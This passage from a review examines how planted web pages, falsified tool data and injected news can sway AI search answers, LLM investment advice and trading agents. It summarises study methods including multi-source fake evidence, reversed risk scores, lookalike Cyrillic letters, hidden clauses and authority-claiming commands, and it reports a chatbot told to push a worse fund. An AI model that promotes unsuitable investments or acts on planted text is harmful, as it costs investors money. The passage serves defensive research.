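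Scam sites displaced small brands most often, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up scam sites. This fits the explanation about scarce sources, because if a brand has no website for a region, no official page competes with a fake one. The test did not examine that explanation, and it did not count how many people lost money.

### The false footballer and his adviser

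One criminal case connects false online information, AI search and investment fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon alleges in *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged With Defrauding Over Two Dozen* (2026) that Daejon Love and Taylor Chan took about $1.3 million from women for investments that did not exist. Investigators have identified 26 victims. Love allegedly posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player, and Chan as the financial adviser who had made him rich. Fortune (2026) adds that Love sometimes claimed to be a Swiss property investor instead. Police arrested both men on 24 August 2026. These are allegations, and neither man has been convicted.

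*How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) quotes an FBI affidavit in which an agent states that search engines and AI "occasionally" described Love as a genuine 49ers player because of his false posts on social media. Investigators sometimes got the same result when they searched for his name in January 2026. The quoted passage does not suggest that AI search also described Chan as a genuine adviser.

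This is good evidence that false text on the open web reached live search products and changed what they told people. The affidavit does not show that Love intended this. He bought followers and views and posted videos of himself in team clothing, all of which would have impressed the women directly. The alleged scheme began in February 2022, months before ChatGPT's public release.

AI's role in the losses is also an inference. Love met most of the women through dating apps, and he allegedly showed them fake account balances and held video calls with them and Chan. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI, and neither it nor Cohen's article identifies a victim who relied on an AI answer. The people who told Cohen that the case was about AI search, or explained how AI search had been fooled, included a public relations executive and the founders of two companies that help advisers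 track or improve their visibility in AI search.

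## Can planted text change investment advice and portfolio weights?

A language model has more information to set against planted text when it recommends stocks or funds than when it recommends cameras. A listed share has a public price and a known issuer, and a model has usually learned a great deal about famous companies in training. The client also has a risk profile, meaning how much loss they are willing and able to bear, so a fund that suits one person may be wrong for another. A shopper usually buys one camera, but an investment adviser often recommends *weights*, the percentages of the client's money to put into each asset. Planted text can therefore partly succeed, for example by raising a fund's weight from 5% to 10%, without making that fund the adviser's first choice.

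### What models recommend without an attack

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models to recommend stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings products. Their 16,200 prompts varied the budget, investment term, client's risk tolerance, market conditions and product category. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 567,000 responses.

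The Gini index measures how concentrated a model's recommendations are. It is 0 when a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 when nearly everything goes to a few. For the money that models assigned to stocks, the average was 0.95. That figure is high partly because the index covers every product that a model named at least once, so hundreds of rare suggestions push it up even if the model's usual choices are sensible.

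Qwen-Plus allocated 31.57% of its total recommended stock investment to Apple. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by amount for all seven models, and GPT-4o named it in about 83% of its answers. Both companies are among the largest in the world, so some of this preference is reasonable. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from training data, which contains far more about famous companies than obscure ones. Four prompts meant to reduce the bias, such as telling the model to be a fair recommender, lowered the average Gini index by only 0.02. All seven models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

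The models agreed less on how to divide money among types of asset. Qwen-Plus put 65.22% into mutual funds, GPT-4o favoured savings and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured stocks, though every model gave cryptocurrencies the smallest share. Text promoting an unknown stock or a new coin therefore has to overcome the models' strong tendency to recommend famous names. That tendency may not protect a client who has ruled out those names, for example by asking only about small companies or new coins.

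Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, examined how much a client's circumstances affect the portfolio weights that language models choose. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and debts were almost uncorrelated, to separate the effect of each. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 kinds of investment. For each type of asset, the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the weights from the client's details, and calculated how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

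If sⱼ is the contribution of detail j, as a share of the total, the concentration is

FC = Σ sⱼ².

FC is 1 if a single detail decides everything and 1/k if k details matter equally. For GPT-4o's weights in equities (shares and share funds), FC was 0.78, because the client's stated risk tolerance contributed 88.2% of the total. For GPT-5.4, risk tolerance contributed 55.3%. Income mattered very little, although low-income clients may be unable to afford losses they say they would accept. Ross and Lo call this reliance on one or two details *heuristic collapse*.

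If a model gives most weight to whether a fund matches the client's stated risk tolerance, a seller could try to exploit this with a page that presents a speculative fund as a cautious one. Ross and Lo did not test such an attack, and their 20 options were generic categories, such as growth stocks and municipal bonds, which no single seller owns.

The study also tested the effect of web search. The model used it for none of the clients when it was merely available, for 0.7% when the prompt encouraged it, and for 99.9% when the prompt required it. Without that requirement, a planted page would almost never have reached the model.

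When the three GPT-5.4 versions had to search, they gave different clients more similar portfolios. Ross and Lo measured similarity by adding up the smaller of two clients' weights for each product and dividing by the sum of the larger weights. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with nothing in common score 0. Average similarity for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Ross and Lo suggest that search pulls the recommendations towards a common set of current products. Ordinary web pages can therefore change portfolio weights, and a planted page might move many clients' money in the same direction.

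### From a choice to a portfolio weight

Most experiments on planted text measure how often a model picks the target. To see what that could mean for a portfolio, suppose that an adviser chooses among five funds and picks each in 20% of runs. The target's odds are the chance that the adviser picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't, or 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. An attack that triples the odds raises them to 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75/1.75 = 42.9%. In general, an attack that multiplies the odds by k changes a probability p to

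p′ = kp/(1 − p + kp).

Each of the other four funds falls to 14.3%. The factor of three is invented, but it is close to a measured one. In the test with fictitious and real cameras, the rise from 34.0% to 59.4% multiplied the odds by about 2.8.

Suppose also that the target then loses 20% and every other fund gains 6%. If the target's weight is w, the portfolio's percentage return is

R = −20w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 26w,

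so each extra percentage point in the target costs the client 0.26 points of return. The total loss depends on how the adviser turns its preferences into weights.

| How the adviser sets weights | Target's weight after the attack | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each fund's probability | 42.9% | 0.8% | −5.1% |
| All the money in the fund it picks | 100% in 42.9% of runs, otherwise 0% | 0.8% on average | −5.1% on average |
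| In proportion, with at most 25% in one fund | 25% | 0.8% | −0.5% |

With proportional weights, every client loses 5.1%. If the adviser puts all the money into the fund it picks, the average loss is the same, but each client either gains 6% or loses 20%. The attack raises the share who lose 20% from one in five to more than two in five. Some developers run a model several times and take the most frequent answer to reduce random errors. Here that would increase the average loss, because the target is three times as likely to be picked as any rival. It would almost always be the most frequent answer, so almost every client would lose 20%.

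The 25% cap on each fund reduces the loss from the attack from 5.9 points of return to 1.3. It works less well against somebody who promotes several bad funds at once, since each could reach 25% of the portfolio.

A cap also doesn't make the permitted amount safe. In *PORTBENCH*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) had ten recent models build portfolios from 183 instruments, using historical data and no attack. In a replay of the 2022 cryptocurrency collapse, six of the ten exceeded a conservative client's loss limit. Their cryptocurrency holdings were small and within the permitted caps, but those assets lost 50% to 70% of their value. In ordinary conditions, 27 of the 30 combinations of model and client profile failed to beat an equal split on risk-adjusted return, so the equal split in the example is not an unfairly weak starting point.

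The target's starting probability matters as much as the attack's strength. If the target starts at 1%, tripling its odds raises it to only 2.9%. If it starts at 31.57%, the share that Qwen-Plus gave to Apple, the same attack raises it to 58.1%. An unknown fund would therefore gain little weight, but a small fund or a thinly traded coin may need very little money to benefit.

Rounding can hide or enlarge a small effect. In Ross and Lo's tests without search, 89% to 100% of the weights were multiples of five. An adviser that rounds to the nearest multiple of five would leave the target at 20% if the attack raised its unrounded weight to 22%, but would move it to 25% if the unrounded weight reached 23%. With compulsory search, only 63% to 69% of the GPT-5.4 versions' weights were multiples of five, so smaller changes could show up.

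All of this assumes that an investment's portfolio weight follows the probability that the model would select it. It may not, because a model dividing a client's money writes the percentages directly. The model might consistently give 5% to an investment it would never pick first, or refuse to put more than 10% into anything unfamiliar. Researchers could test the assumption by giving a model the same funds and clients with and without promotional text about one fund, then comparing the average weights. None of the experiments described here does that, though other researchers may have.

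### Planted pages about investments

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that tested old search spam) comes closest to testing whether attacks on product choice also work on investments. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, eleven each on finance, health, law and consumer technology. The finance questions include comparisons of exchange-traded funds and requests for investment strategies.

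The researchers ran 13 models on 308 cases each. In 44 cases, the model received unaltered Google results. In the other 264, planted pages replaced the top result or the top three. The software automatically returned these altered results for the model's first search, so this test, like most of the earlier ones, did not test whether a search would find the planted pages. The promoted products were invented, and a human reviewer replaced any name that matched a real one.

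A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target. Under the finance rules, an attack succeeded if the answer recommended investing in the target, supported its claimed return or risk, or treated it as a legitimate option for the client's goal. Such an answer still counted as a success if it also advised consulting a professional. The attack failed if the answer rejected the target, recommended only standard alternatives, or never mentioned the target. This test is fairly lenient, because an adviser could call a fund a legitimate option and still allocate no money to it.

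Across all subjects, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. No model endorsed a target in runs without planted pages. The table pools results from the 13 models, and each success rate is based on 143 attacks.

| Planted material | Finance | Health | Law | Consumer technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in a page | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
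| False evidence hidden in a page | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Claim in the search extract but not on the page | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| One source posing as an authority | 2.1% | 7.0% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Three apparently independent sources | 10.5% | 8.4% | 42.0% | 38.5% |
| Three sources, with later ones citing earlier ones | 18.2% | 23.1% | 42.0% | 65.7% |

Finance was the hardest subject to attack. Averaged over the six kinds of material, about 5% of finance attacks succeeded, compared with 7% in health, 19% in law and 22% in consumer technology. Most of the attacks that worked in finance also worked in other subjects, and they built up false evidence from several sources instead of giving orders.

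Models also varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus each faced 66 finance attacks and never endorsed the target. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the target in 24.2% of its finance attacks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15.2%, and these two models account for more than half of the finance successes. One subject is not enough to judge a model by, since Qwen3.6-Plus endorsed 31.8% of the targets in consumer technology.

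Chen and colleagues do not establish why finance was harder. Models may have stronger preferences about how to invest than about which password manager to buy, or training may have made them less likely to accept claims of unusual returns. The invented targets may also have been less believable in finance. With only eleven questions per subject, a few implausible targets could account for much of the difference.

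In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, across all subjects, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page from the apparently independent set, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference. Someone promoting a fund would therefore gain more from a fake institution, a news story and a forum discussion that seem to agree than from three copies of the same claim.

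Some failed attacks still changed the advice. A judge scored each answer from 0 (full agreement with a reference answer) to 1 (full agreement with the attacker). An answer that mentions the target neutrally scores 0.25, and one that offers it as a real option alongside the standard advice scores 0.5. In 75 of the 813 failed finance attacks, the score was at least 0.3 higher than in the matching run without planted pages. These 75 shifts outnumber the 45 finance attacks that succeeded outright, and none of the other three subjects had as many.

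Two runs of the same model can differ without any attack, so the planted pages may not have caused all of those shifts. The hidden-text attacks give a rough idea of this variation because they almost never worked. Across all subjects, about 2.5% of the failed attacks with hidden commands showed a shift that large, compared with 15.0% of the failed attacks with sources that cited one another, so some of the shifts probably do come from the attack. Partial shifts could matter more for a portfolio than for a purchase, since an adviser might give a small weight to a fund that it mentions favourably but doesn't recommend first.

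The success rates can't be put into the earlier formula because the invented products started from 0%, and multiplying odds of zero gives zero. As a rough bound, if Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, gave every finance target it endorsed the full 25% allowed by the cap, about 6% of clients' money would go to the targets on average. This assumes that the planted pages always reach the model, and it ignores any weight that partial shifts might add.

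### False data from a financial tool

Changing the data an adviser receives from a market-data service can have much larger effects. In *Sell Me This Stock*, eight models gave investment advice in 23-turn conversations, each run once with accurate tool data and once with false data. With the false data, the models recommended investments unsuited to the client's risk profile in 65% to 99% of turns.

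*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what appears to be an earlier version of the same experiment, with seven models and ten clients. Each adviser could call one tool for market data, one for news and one for its notes about the client. The researchers reversed the market-data tool's risk scores by replacing each score r with 6 − r, so a speculative stock such as Tesla changed from 5, the highest risk, to 1. They also made risky stocks look less volatile and safer ones more volatile, added misleading headlines, and labelled as low-risk a fund that triples the daily movements of a stock index.

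A turn counted as a violation if any recommended investment had a true risk score above the client's limit, which was 2 for low risk tolerance, 3 for moderate and 5 for high. The models committed violations in 65% to 93% of turns with false data, compared with 46% to 78% with accurate data. Wu and colleagues attribute the high rate with accurate data partly to the choice of only ten stocks and partly to clients whose stated preferences did not match their behaviour. The 65% to 99% rate of unsuitable advice under attack in *Sell Me This Stock* may likewise include advice that would have been unsuitable without the attack.

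The models' use of the false numbers is stronger evidence. In *Sell Me This Stock*, 80% of the risk scores the advisers cited matched the altered value exactly, and no adviser questioned the data in any of 1,840 turns. The advisers also described risky stocks in reassuring terms, at rates from 14% for Qwen2.5-7B to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. False data in the current turn alone produced 95% of the violations, so the attack did not need to corrupt the adviser's notes over a long conversation.

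A common quality score did not reveal the problem because it compared the recommendations with expert stock rankings that were the same for every client. Replacing a defensive stock such as Verizon with Amazon barely lowered the score, even if the client had asked for low risk.

None of this shows that a web page could have the same effect. Someone who writes a promotional page normally can't change the risk scores that a market-data service sends to an adviser. To do that, they would have to break into the service, run it themselves or persuade the user to install a tool they control. Wu and colleagues call the full version deliberately extreme and present it as a stress test, not a realistic attack.

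Their test with misleading headlines alone is closer to what an outsider could write. The headlines described speculative stocks as defensive and defensive ones as speculative, and every number stayed accurate. Wu and colleagues measured how far the recommended list differed from the one in the accurate session, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines which stocks appear and in what order. The headlines produced an average difference of 0.176, a little under half the effect of the full attack. This shows that the advisers' choices responded to wording, but a different list isn't necessarily a less suitable one. The researchers also put the headlines directly into the news tool, so nobody had to get them published or retrieved. (Wu and colleagues cite other work in which altered financial news led to trading losses.)

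Another SearchGEO experiment suggests how a web author might gain control of a tool. Chen and colleagues planted pages recommending invented add-ons for AI agents, which users would install to handle tasks such as payroll, travel and trading. GPT-5.4-mini, which had endorsed no finance target, recommended the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. On at least two of the three platforms tested, it recommended a trading add-on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, but it also rejected genuine software in eight of ten cases on one platform when there was no attack.

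If a user followed the advice and installed such an add-on, its author could supply false risk scores. The two experiments test different steps of this attack, mostly on different models, and neither tests the whole attack. A model that rightly ignores praise for an unknown fund may still be vulnerable if it relies on financial data from an unknown source.

### Models are good at spotting obvious fraud

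*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that models resisted supporting investments that showed signs of fraud, much more than the results so far might suggest. Powdthavee gave seven models twelve investment proposals, ranging from an S&P 500 index fund to schemes with impossible returns, and collected 3,360 advisory conversations. He also asked 1,201 members of the public to play the same advisory role.

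At the start of the conversation, the models endorsed none of the fraudulent investments, while people endorsed 13% to 14% of them. It made almost no difference whether the client asked for an honest assessment or had already shown enthusiasm for the scheme. After further pressure from the client, an adviser switched to endorsing the investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

Part of the gap reflects the models' general caution. They endorsed only 44.1% of the legitimate low-risk investments, while people endorsed 78.3%, and an adviser that rarely endorses anything will also endorse few frauds. But caution doesn't explain all of it, since the models clearly distinguished the low-risk funds from the frauds.

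Some models had weaknesses that don't show in the totals. GPT-4o mini's warnings about the fraudulent schemes weakened by 2.33 points on a 0-to-5 scale after one round of pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much milder warnings than the other models about medium-risk investments, and it was also less alert to schemes whose returns were implausible but not impossible. In SearchGEO, newer Gemini models were the easiest to influence on finance. The two Gemini findings may be connected, but they come from different models and tests.

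Powdthavee's experiment and SearchGEO test different skills. In Powdthavee's experiment, the client applied the pressure, and the proposal contained warning signs, such as a return that no honest investment could guarantee. Nobody planted web pages with false evidence for the scheme. In SearchGEO, the attack pages kept the background facts accurate and falsified only the central claim about the target, and the researchers removed some wording about guaranteed returns for ethical reasons. A promoter who leaves out the obvious warning signs is more likely to get past a model that is good at recognising them.

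The participants were also lay people, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot gives better warnings than a qualified adviser. In the test with continued pressure, 28.8% of participants wrote answers that were too short, off topic or contained no assessment, and Powdthavee relied on their own reports of whether they had kept warning the client. Still, a person who would otherwise ask a friend about a suspicious scheme might be safer asking one of these models, provided the model receives the signs of fraud and not only the promoter's version of the facts.

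### Do people follow bad advice from a chatbot?

Manipulated advice harms clients financially only if they act on it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. The three economists ran an online experiment to test whether people would follow a chatbot's advice to choose a fund that was certain to leave them worse off.

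Participants first chose how much of their income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same fictitious index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. If x is the contribution, β the fixed charge and α the percentage charge, the final value is proportional to

(x − β)(1 − α).

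For a contribution of 100, this gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 for the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 for the second, so the second is better however the index performs. For contributions below about 66.7, the first is better. Because one fund is certain to beat the other in either case, the researchers can clearly identify bad advice without considering the participant's attitude to risk. This is rarely possible with ordinary investment questions.

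The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, was instructed to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. Participants did not know about the instruction. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the participant's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
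| Lay person paid a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Bad advice from the unlabelled chatbot cut that to 34.4%, a drop of 29.3 percentage points. For someone who already relies on a chatbot that gives good advice, the more relevant comparison is between the 87.2% who chose the better fund with good advice and the 34.4% who did so with bad advice, a difference of 52.8 points.

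When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model to identify the better fund without promoting either, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests, so the chatbot's bad advice did not come from misunderstanding the fees. Telling participants that the bank might benefit from their choice didn't make them noticeably more sceptical. They did not learn which choice would benefit the bank, so a more specific disclosure might work better.

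In this experiment the bias came from the chatbot's operator, not from text planted by an outsider. The result is good evidence of how people respond once a chatbot promotes a bad fund, but not of how easily a web page could make a chatbot promote one. The operator's instruction also applied throughout the conversation, so the chatbot kept promoting its fund when participants asked questions. A model that suggests a fund because of a planted page might withdraw the suggestion after one sceptical question about fees.

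The stakes were low as well. Participants earned an average of £4.46, and for someone who contributed 100 units each period, the worse fund paid only 2.2% less. People might check the advice more carefully with their savings at risk. But participants could see both funds' exact fees on the decision screen, and about two-thirds of those who received bad advice from the chatbot still chose the worse fund.

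## Can planted news and posts mislead automated trading, and what does it cost?

In the fund experiment, the participants made the final choice, but automated trading can remove that step. A *trading agent* is a system that uses a language model to read news or data and then issues orders to buy, hold or sell. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood now lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. A false story that reaches such an agent can cause a trade before anyone checks it. But a trade based on a false story can still make money, so the number of changed trades doesn't show how much an attack costs.

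### From a headline to an order

Some trading systems use language models only to interpret the news, and a fixed rule then decides what to trade. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system of this kind. A model first identifies the company that a headline is about. It then gives the headline a sentiment score from −1 (very bad for the company) to 1 (very good). The system averages each company's scores for the day, then averages the last seven days to get a smoother figure, s̄. A separate model forecasts Δ, the next day's proportional change in the share price. The system combines the two into one signal,

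Σ = w_p Δ + w_n s̄,

where the weights w_p and w_n add up to one. If Σ is above a threshold τ, the system buys the stock. If Σ is below −τ, it sells the stock short, which is a bet that the price will fall. Otherwise it holds cash. The order goes through when the market opens the next day, and the return depends on what the price does after that.

A change in the sentiment score therefore affects the order only if it moves Σ across a threshold. In an invented example, both weights are 0.5, the forecast is a 2% rise and the threshold for buying is 0.15. The signal Σ is then 0.01 + 0.5s̄, so the system buys whenever s̄ is above 0.28.

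| Case | Score on each of the previous six days | Today's score | Seven-day average | Signal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good news, no attack | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 | Buy |
| Very good news, attack | 0.60 | −0.90 | 0.39 | 0.20 | Buy |
| Fairly good news, no attack | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | Buy |
| Fairly good news, attack | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.14 | Hold cash |

Lowering the day's score by 0.3 cancels a purchase when the news is only fairly good, but even a drop of 1.5 changes nothing when the news is very good. If the system would have put 10% of its capital into the stock and the price then rises by 4%, it misses a gain of 0.4% of its capital. If the price falls by 4%, it avoids a loss of the same size. The false score also stays in the average for seven days, so it can change an order later in the week.

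### One changed word in a tweet

Researchers were already testing attacks on text-based stock prediction before ChatGPT existed. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), Xie, Wang and colleagues tested three small neural networks that read tweets and past prices and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. An outsider can't edit other people's tweets, so the attack posted a new tweet that quoted a genuine one with one word replaced by a near-synonym. In the published example, the change made an announcement about the mining company BHP slightly ungrammatical, and the prediction switched from up to down.

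One such tweet reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions, depending on the network and the search method, compared with 4.5% to 11.9% for a random change. In a simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one network's predictions for about two years ended with about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it. The strategy therefore lost money even without the attack, and the often-quoted additional loss of 32% is a share of the starting capital.

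The attacker in this test had two advantages over an ordinary Twitter user. Finding the best word required access to the network's parameters, and Xie and colleagues attacked only predictions that turned out to be correct. Somebody posting before the price moves can't know which predictions those are, and would sometimes turn a wrong prediction into a right one. If the trading simulation also attacked only correct predictions, it overstates the loss.

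Optimised text has since worked far more often on models that score financial sentiment. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues used gradients to find effective strings of tokens, then had another model turn them into fluent sentences. Their attack succeeded in up to 93.4% of cases on FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. It also cut the accuracy of FinRobot, a financial agent, from 89% to 36% when it ran on the open model Qwen3-8B. These figures measure wrong answers, not how many of those answers would have crossed a trading threshold or lost money.

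### Headlines with changes that readers can't see

Rizvani and colleagues examined how such errors affect the investor's return. They tested two disguised changes. In one, the attacker replaces letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so the system fails to link the headline to the company. In the other, the attacker adds a hidden clause about losses and layoffs, which lowers the sentiment score.

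The simulated system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, using genuine headlines. Without an attack, it earned 19.22%. The researchers then altered every headline about one company on a single day and reran the whole period, repeating this for each company and each day with news.

When the system used FinBERT to analyze the news, the lookalike letters kept it from linking 99.1% of headlines to the company, and the hidden clause reversed the sentiment of 65.6%. The lookalike letters lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average and the hidden clause by 3.18. In the worst case, each lowered it by 17.7 points. The paper's abstract describes this loss as a cut in annual returns, but the researchers measured it over the full 14 months. A typical attack with lookalike letters therefore cost about $37,000 and left the system with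 a profit of about 15.5%, so the owners would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The extreme cases depended heavily on luck. The largest loss came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, while altering Nvidia headlines with lookalike letters one day later raised the return by 4.58 points. Both dates were near the start of the simulation, and Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed decision can affect how the system uses its money from then on. The two attacks had exactly the same worst case, on the same day and stock, which suggests that they changed the same order. Cancelling single orders at random would show how much of the loss comes from the manipulation and how much from disturbing a profitable series of trades.

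The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other models, and the table shows six of the ten models. The average changes are in percentage points and count gains and losses alike.

| Model reading the news | Return without attack | Average change, lookalike letters | Average change, hidden clause | Largest loss from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 3.9 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 | 3.2 | 17.7 |
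| FinGPT | 17.0% | 4.0 | 4.1 | 16.3 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 7.6 |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, often recognised the foreign letters and corrected them, but when there was no attack it earned less than FinLLaMA. Even if every change is treated as a loss, o3 is the more profitable choice only if the chance of one such attack during the 14 months is above about 80%. A trader who thinks an attack unlikely would have a financial reason to choose FinLLaMA, even though it is more vulnerable.

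### False news compared with commands

Text cleaning can remove lookalike letters and hidden clauses, but an ordinary false sentence contains neither. Wang and Saxena tested such sentences on an agent in which GPT-4o-mini reads prices, technical indicators and news, and chooses the trade itself. They compared two kinds of attack. *Information injection* adds false or one-sided market information. *Control injection* adds instructions, such as a claim of authority over the agent or an order to drop its trading rules.

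The test covered 15 US stocks, with 25 texts of the first kind and 20 of the second, each run ten times per stock. Any change in the agent's action or the number of shares counted as a successful attack.

| Attack | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| **Information injection, all texts** | **61.7%** |
| A single false fact | 79.1% |
| A false panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
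| Selected evidence | 52.5% |
| A general claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| **Control injection, all texts** | **13.8%** |
| Claimed authority | 22.8% |
| Changed instructions | 16.9% |
| Orders to bypass trading rules | 8.9% |
| Attempts to misuse tools | 6.7% |

The agent had no tools, so the last group could not work as intended. Without that group, the rate for control injection is 16.2%. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because the agent never changed its decision in 150 repeated runs without an attack.

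For this agent, believable false information clearly worked better than commands. Wang and Saxena explain that the agent is instructed to act on news, so a false report changes the trade without the agent having to break any rule. The result agrees with the SearchGEO tests, where hidden commands never got a model to endorse an invented investment but false evidence sometimes did.

The gap may be larger or smaller for other agents or commands. GPT-4o-mini responded much more readily in Paeng's earbud experiment, where a command more than doubled the target's recommendation rate. The 20 commands were also fixed texts that nobody had optimised. The two categories overlap, since the texts with selected evidence also included an instruction to decide on that evidence alone.

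The main test added the planted text at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena later put false news at the top of the feed without the label, using the 12 texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had never changed its trade with the label present, now changed it in 46% of runs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 34% to 60%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70%. This test used only false news, so it doesn't show whether commands would also work better without the label.

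Using a more capable model gave only partial protection. In a smaller test with five of the strongest texts and five stocks, the attacks changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's trades, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o ignored the false indicator panel, perhaps because it could compare the panel with the real indicators in its input. The input contained nothing it could use to check a false report about a company's executives, and such reports changed 93% of its trades.

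### Which stories worked, and when

Wang and Saxena also wrote short false posts about 22 kinds of event and tested each three times on every stock.

| Category | Mean success rate | Most successful event | Least successful event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 66.7% | Rumour of export controls, 87% | Investigation by the US market regulator, 29% |
| Governance and insiders | 64.4% | Share purchase by an insider, 78% | Finance chief's sudden exit, 44% |
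| Corporate actions | 58.2% | Rumour of a friendly takeover, 78% | Merger blocked by the government, 40% |
| Market activity | 54.4% | Unusual purchases of options, 73% | Predicted buying by option dealers, 36% |
| Earnings and analysts | 45.6% | Better earnings than expected, 71% | Worse earnings than expected, 22% |
| The economy | 48.9% | Surprise in inflation data, 49% | Only one event tested |
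| General mood | 25.6% | Positive, 29% | Negative, 22% |

The category is a rough guide at best, since the highest and lowest results among regulatory events differ by 58 points. Good news tended to work better than bad news. The agent owned no shares at the start, so good news could prompt a purchase, while bad news often left it making no trade, as it had already planned. An attack that left the trade unchanged counted as a failure even if the agent believed the story.

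The agent's planned trade also affected the success rate, for the same reason. Information injection succeeded 68% of the time for the ten stocks the agent planned to hold and 48% for the five it planned to buy. The false indicator panel worked in 91% of runs when the agent planned to hold but only 12% when it planned to buy, because the real indicators already supported the purchase. A single false fact worked more often when the agent planned to buy (100%) than when it planned to hold (69%). These comparisons are between different stocks, so differences between the companies could explain part of the gap. The agent planned to hold both Microsoft and Amazon, yet the average success rate was 34% for Microsoft and 87% for Amazon.

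When the agent already owned shares, no attack changed what it did. It would have sold them even without an attack, so bad news could not change its decision. This result therefore doesn't show that shareholders are safe.

Two planted reports of serious executive misconduct misled the trading agent in every run on all 15 stocks. When Wang and Saxena removed the named source or the urgent wording from one of them, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim. The evidence is thin, because this test used only one stock per report and five runs per version. Some of the removed wording also carried information, such as the mention of a trading halt, which is itself a reason to think something serious has happened. The agent took account of which company a post named, since posts about a different company changed its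 trade in only 7% of cases.

### What happened to the money

The attacker could usually choose the direction of the trade. Among the 543 successful attacks with false events, 87% produced the intended purchase or sale, and most of the others cancelled a purchase after bad news. Whether the trade lost money depended on the market.

Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false story had little effect, with the investor gaining an average of $30 after good news and $125 after bad news. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than without the attack. The gain was $4,904 for Micron and averaged $590 for the other five stocks. The false good news also made the account riskier, increasing its largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Repeated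 bad news cost the agent $309 on average.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link between changed trades and losses. Its program rewrites genuine financial news with small errors, such as a changed number or a reversed cause, and learns which errors affect the trading agent's decisions. In a test on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, the attack changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%), but the return fell only from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival attack methods each changed between 9 and 13 decisions, and the agent earned more under each of them than with no attack, with returns as high as 52.73%.

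AutoRedTrader also had access that an outside author would lack. It could see the agent's returns and decisions, and could alter the agent's instructions to make it overconfident or afraid of losses. When Liu and colleagues stopped it from altering the instructions, the attack still changed 14 decisions, but the agent's return rose to 39.36%. The planted items also made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, far more than one person posting online could expect.

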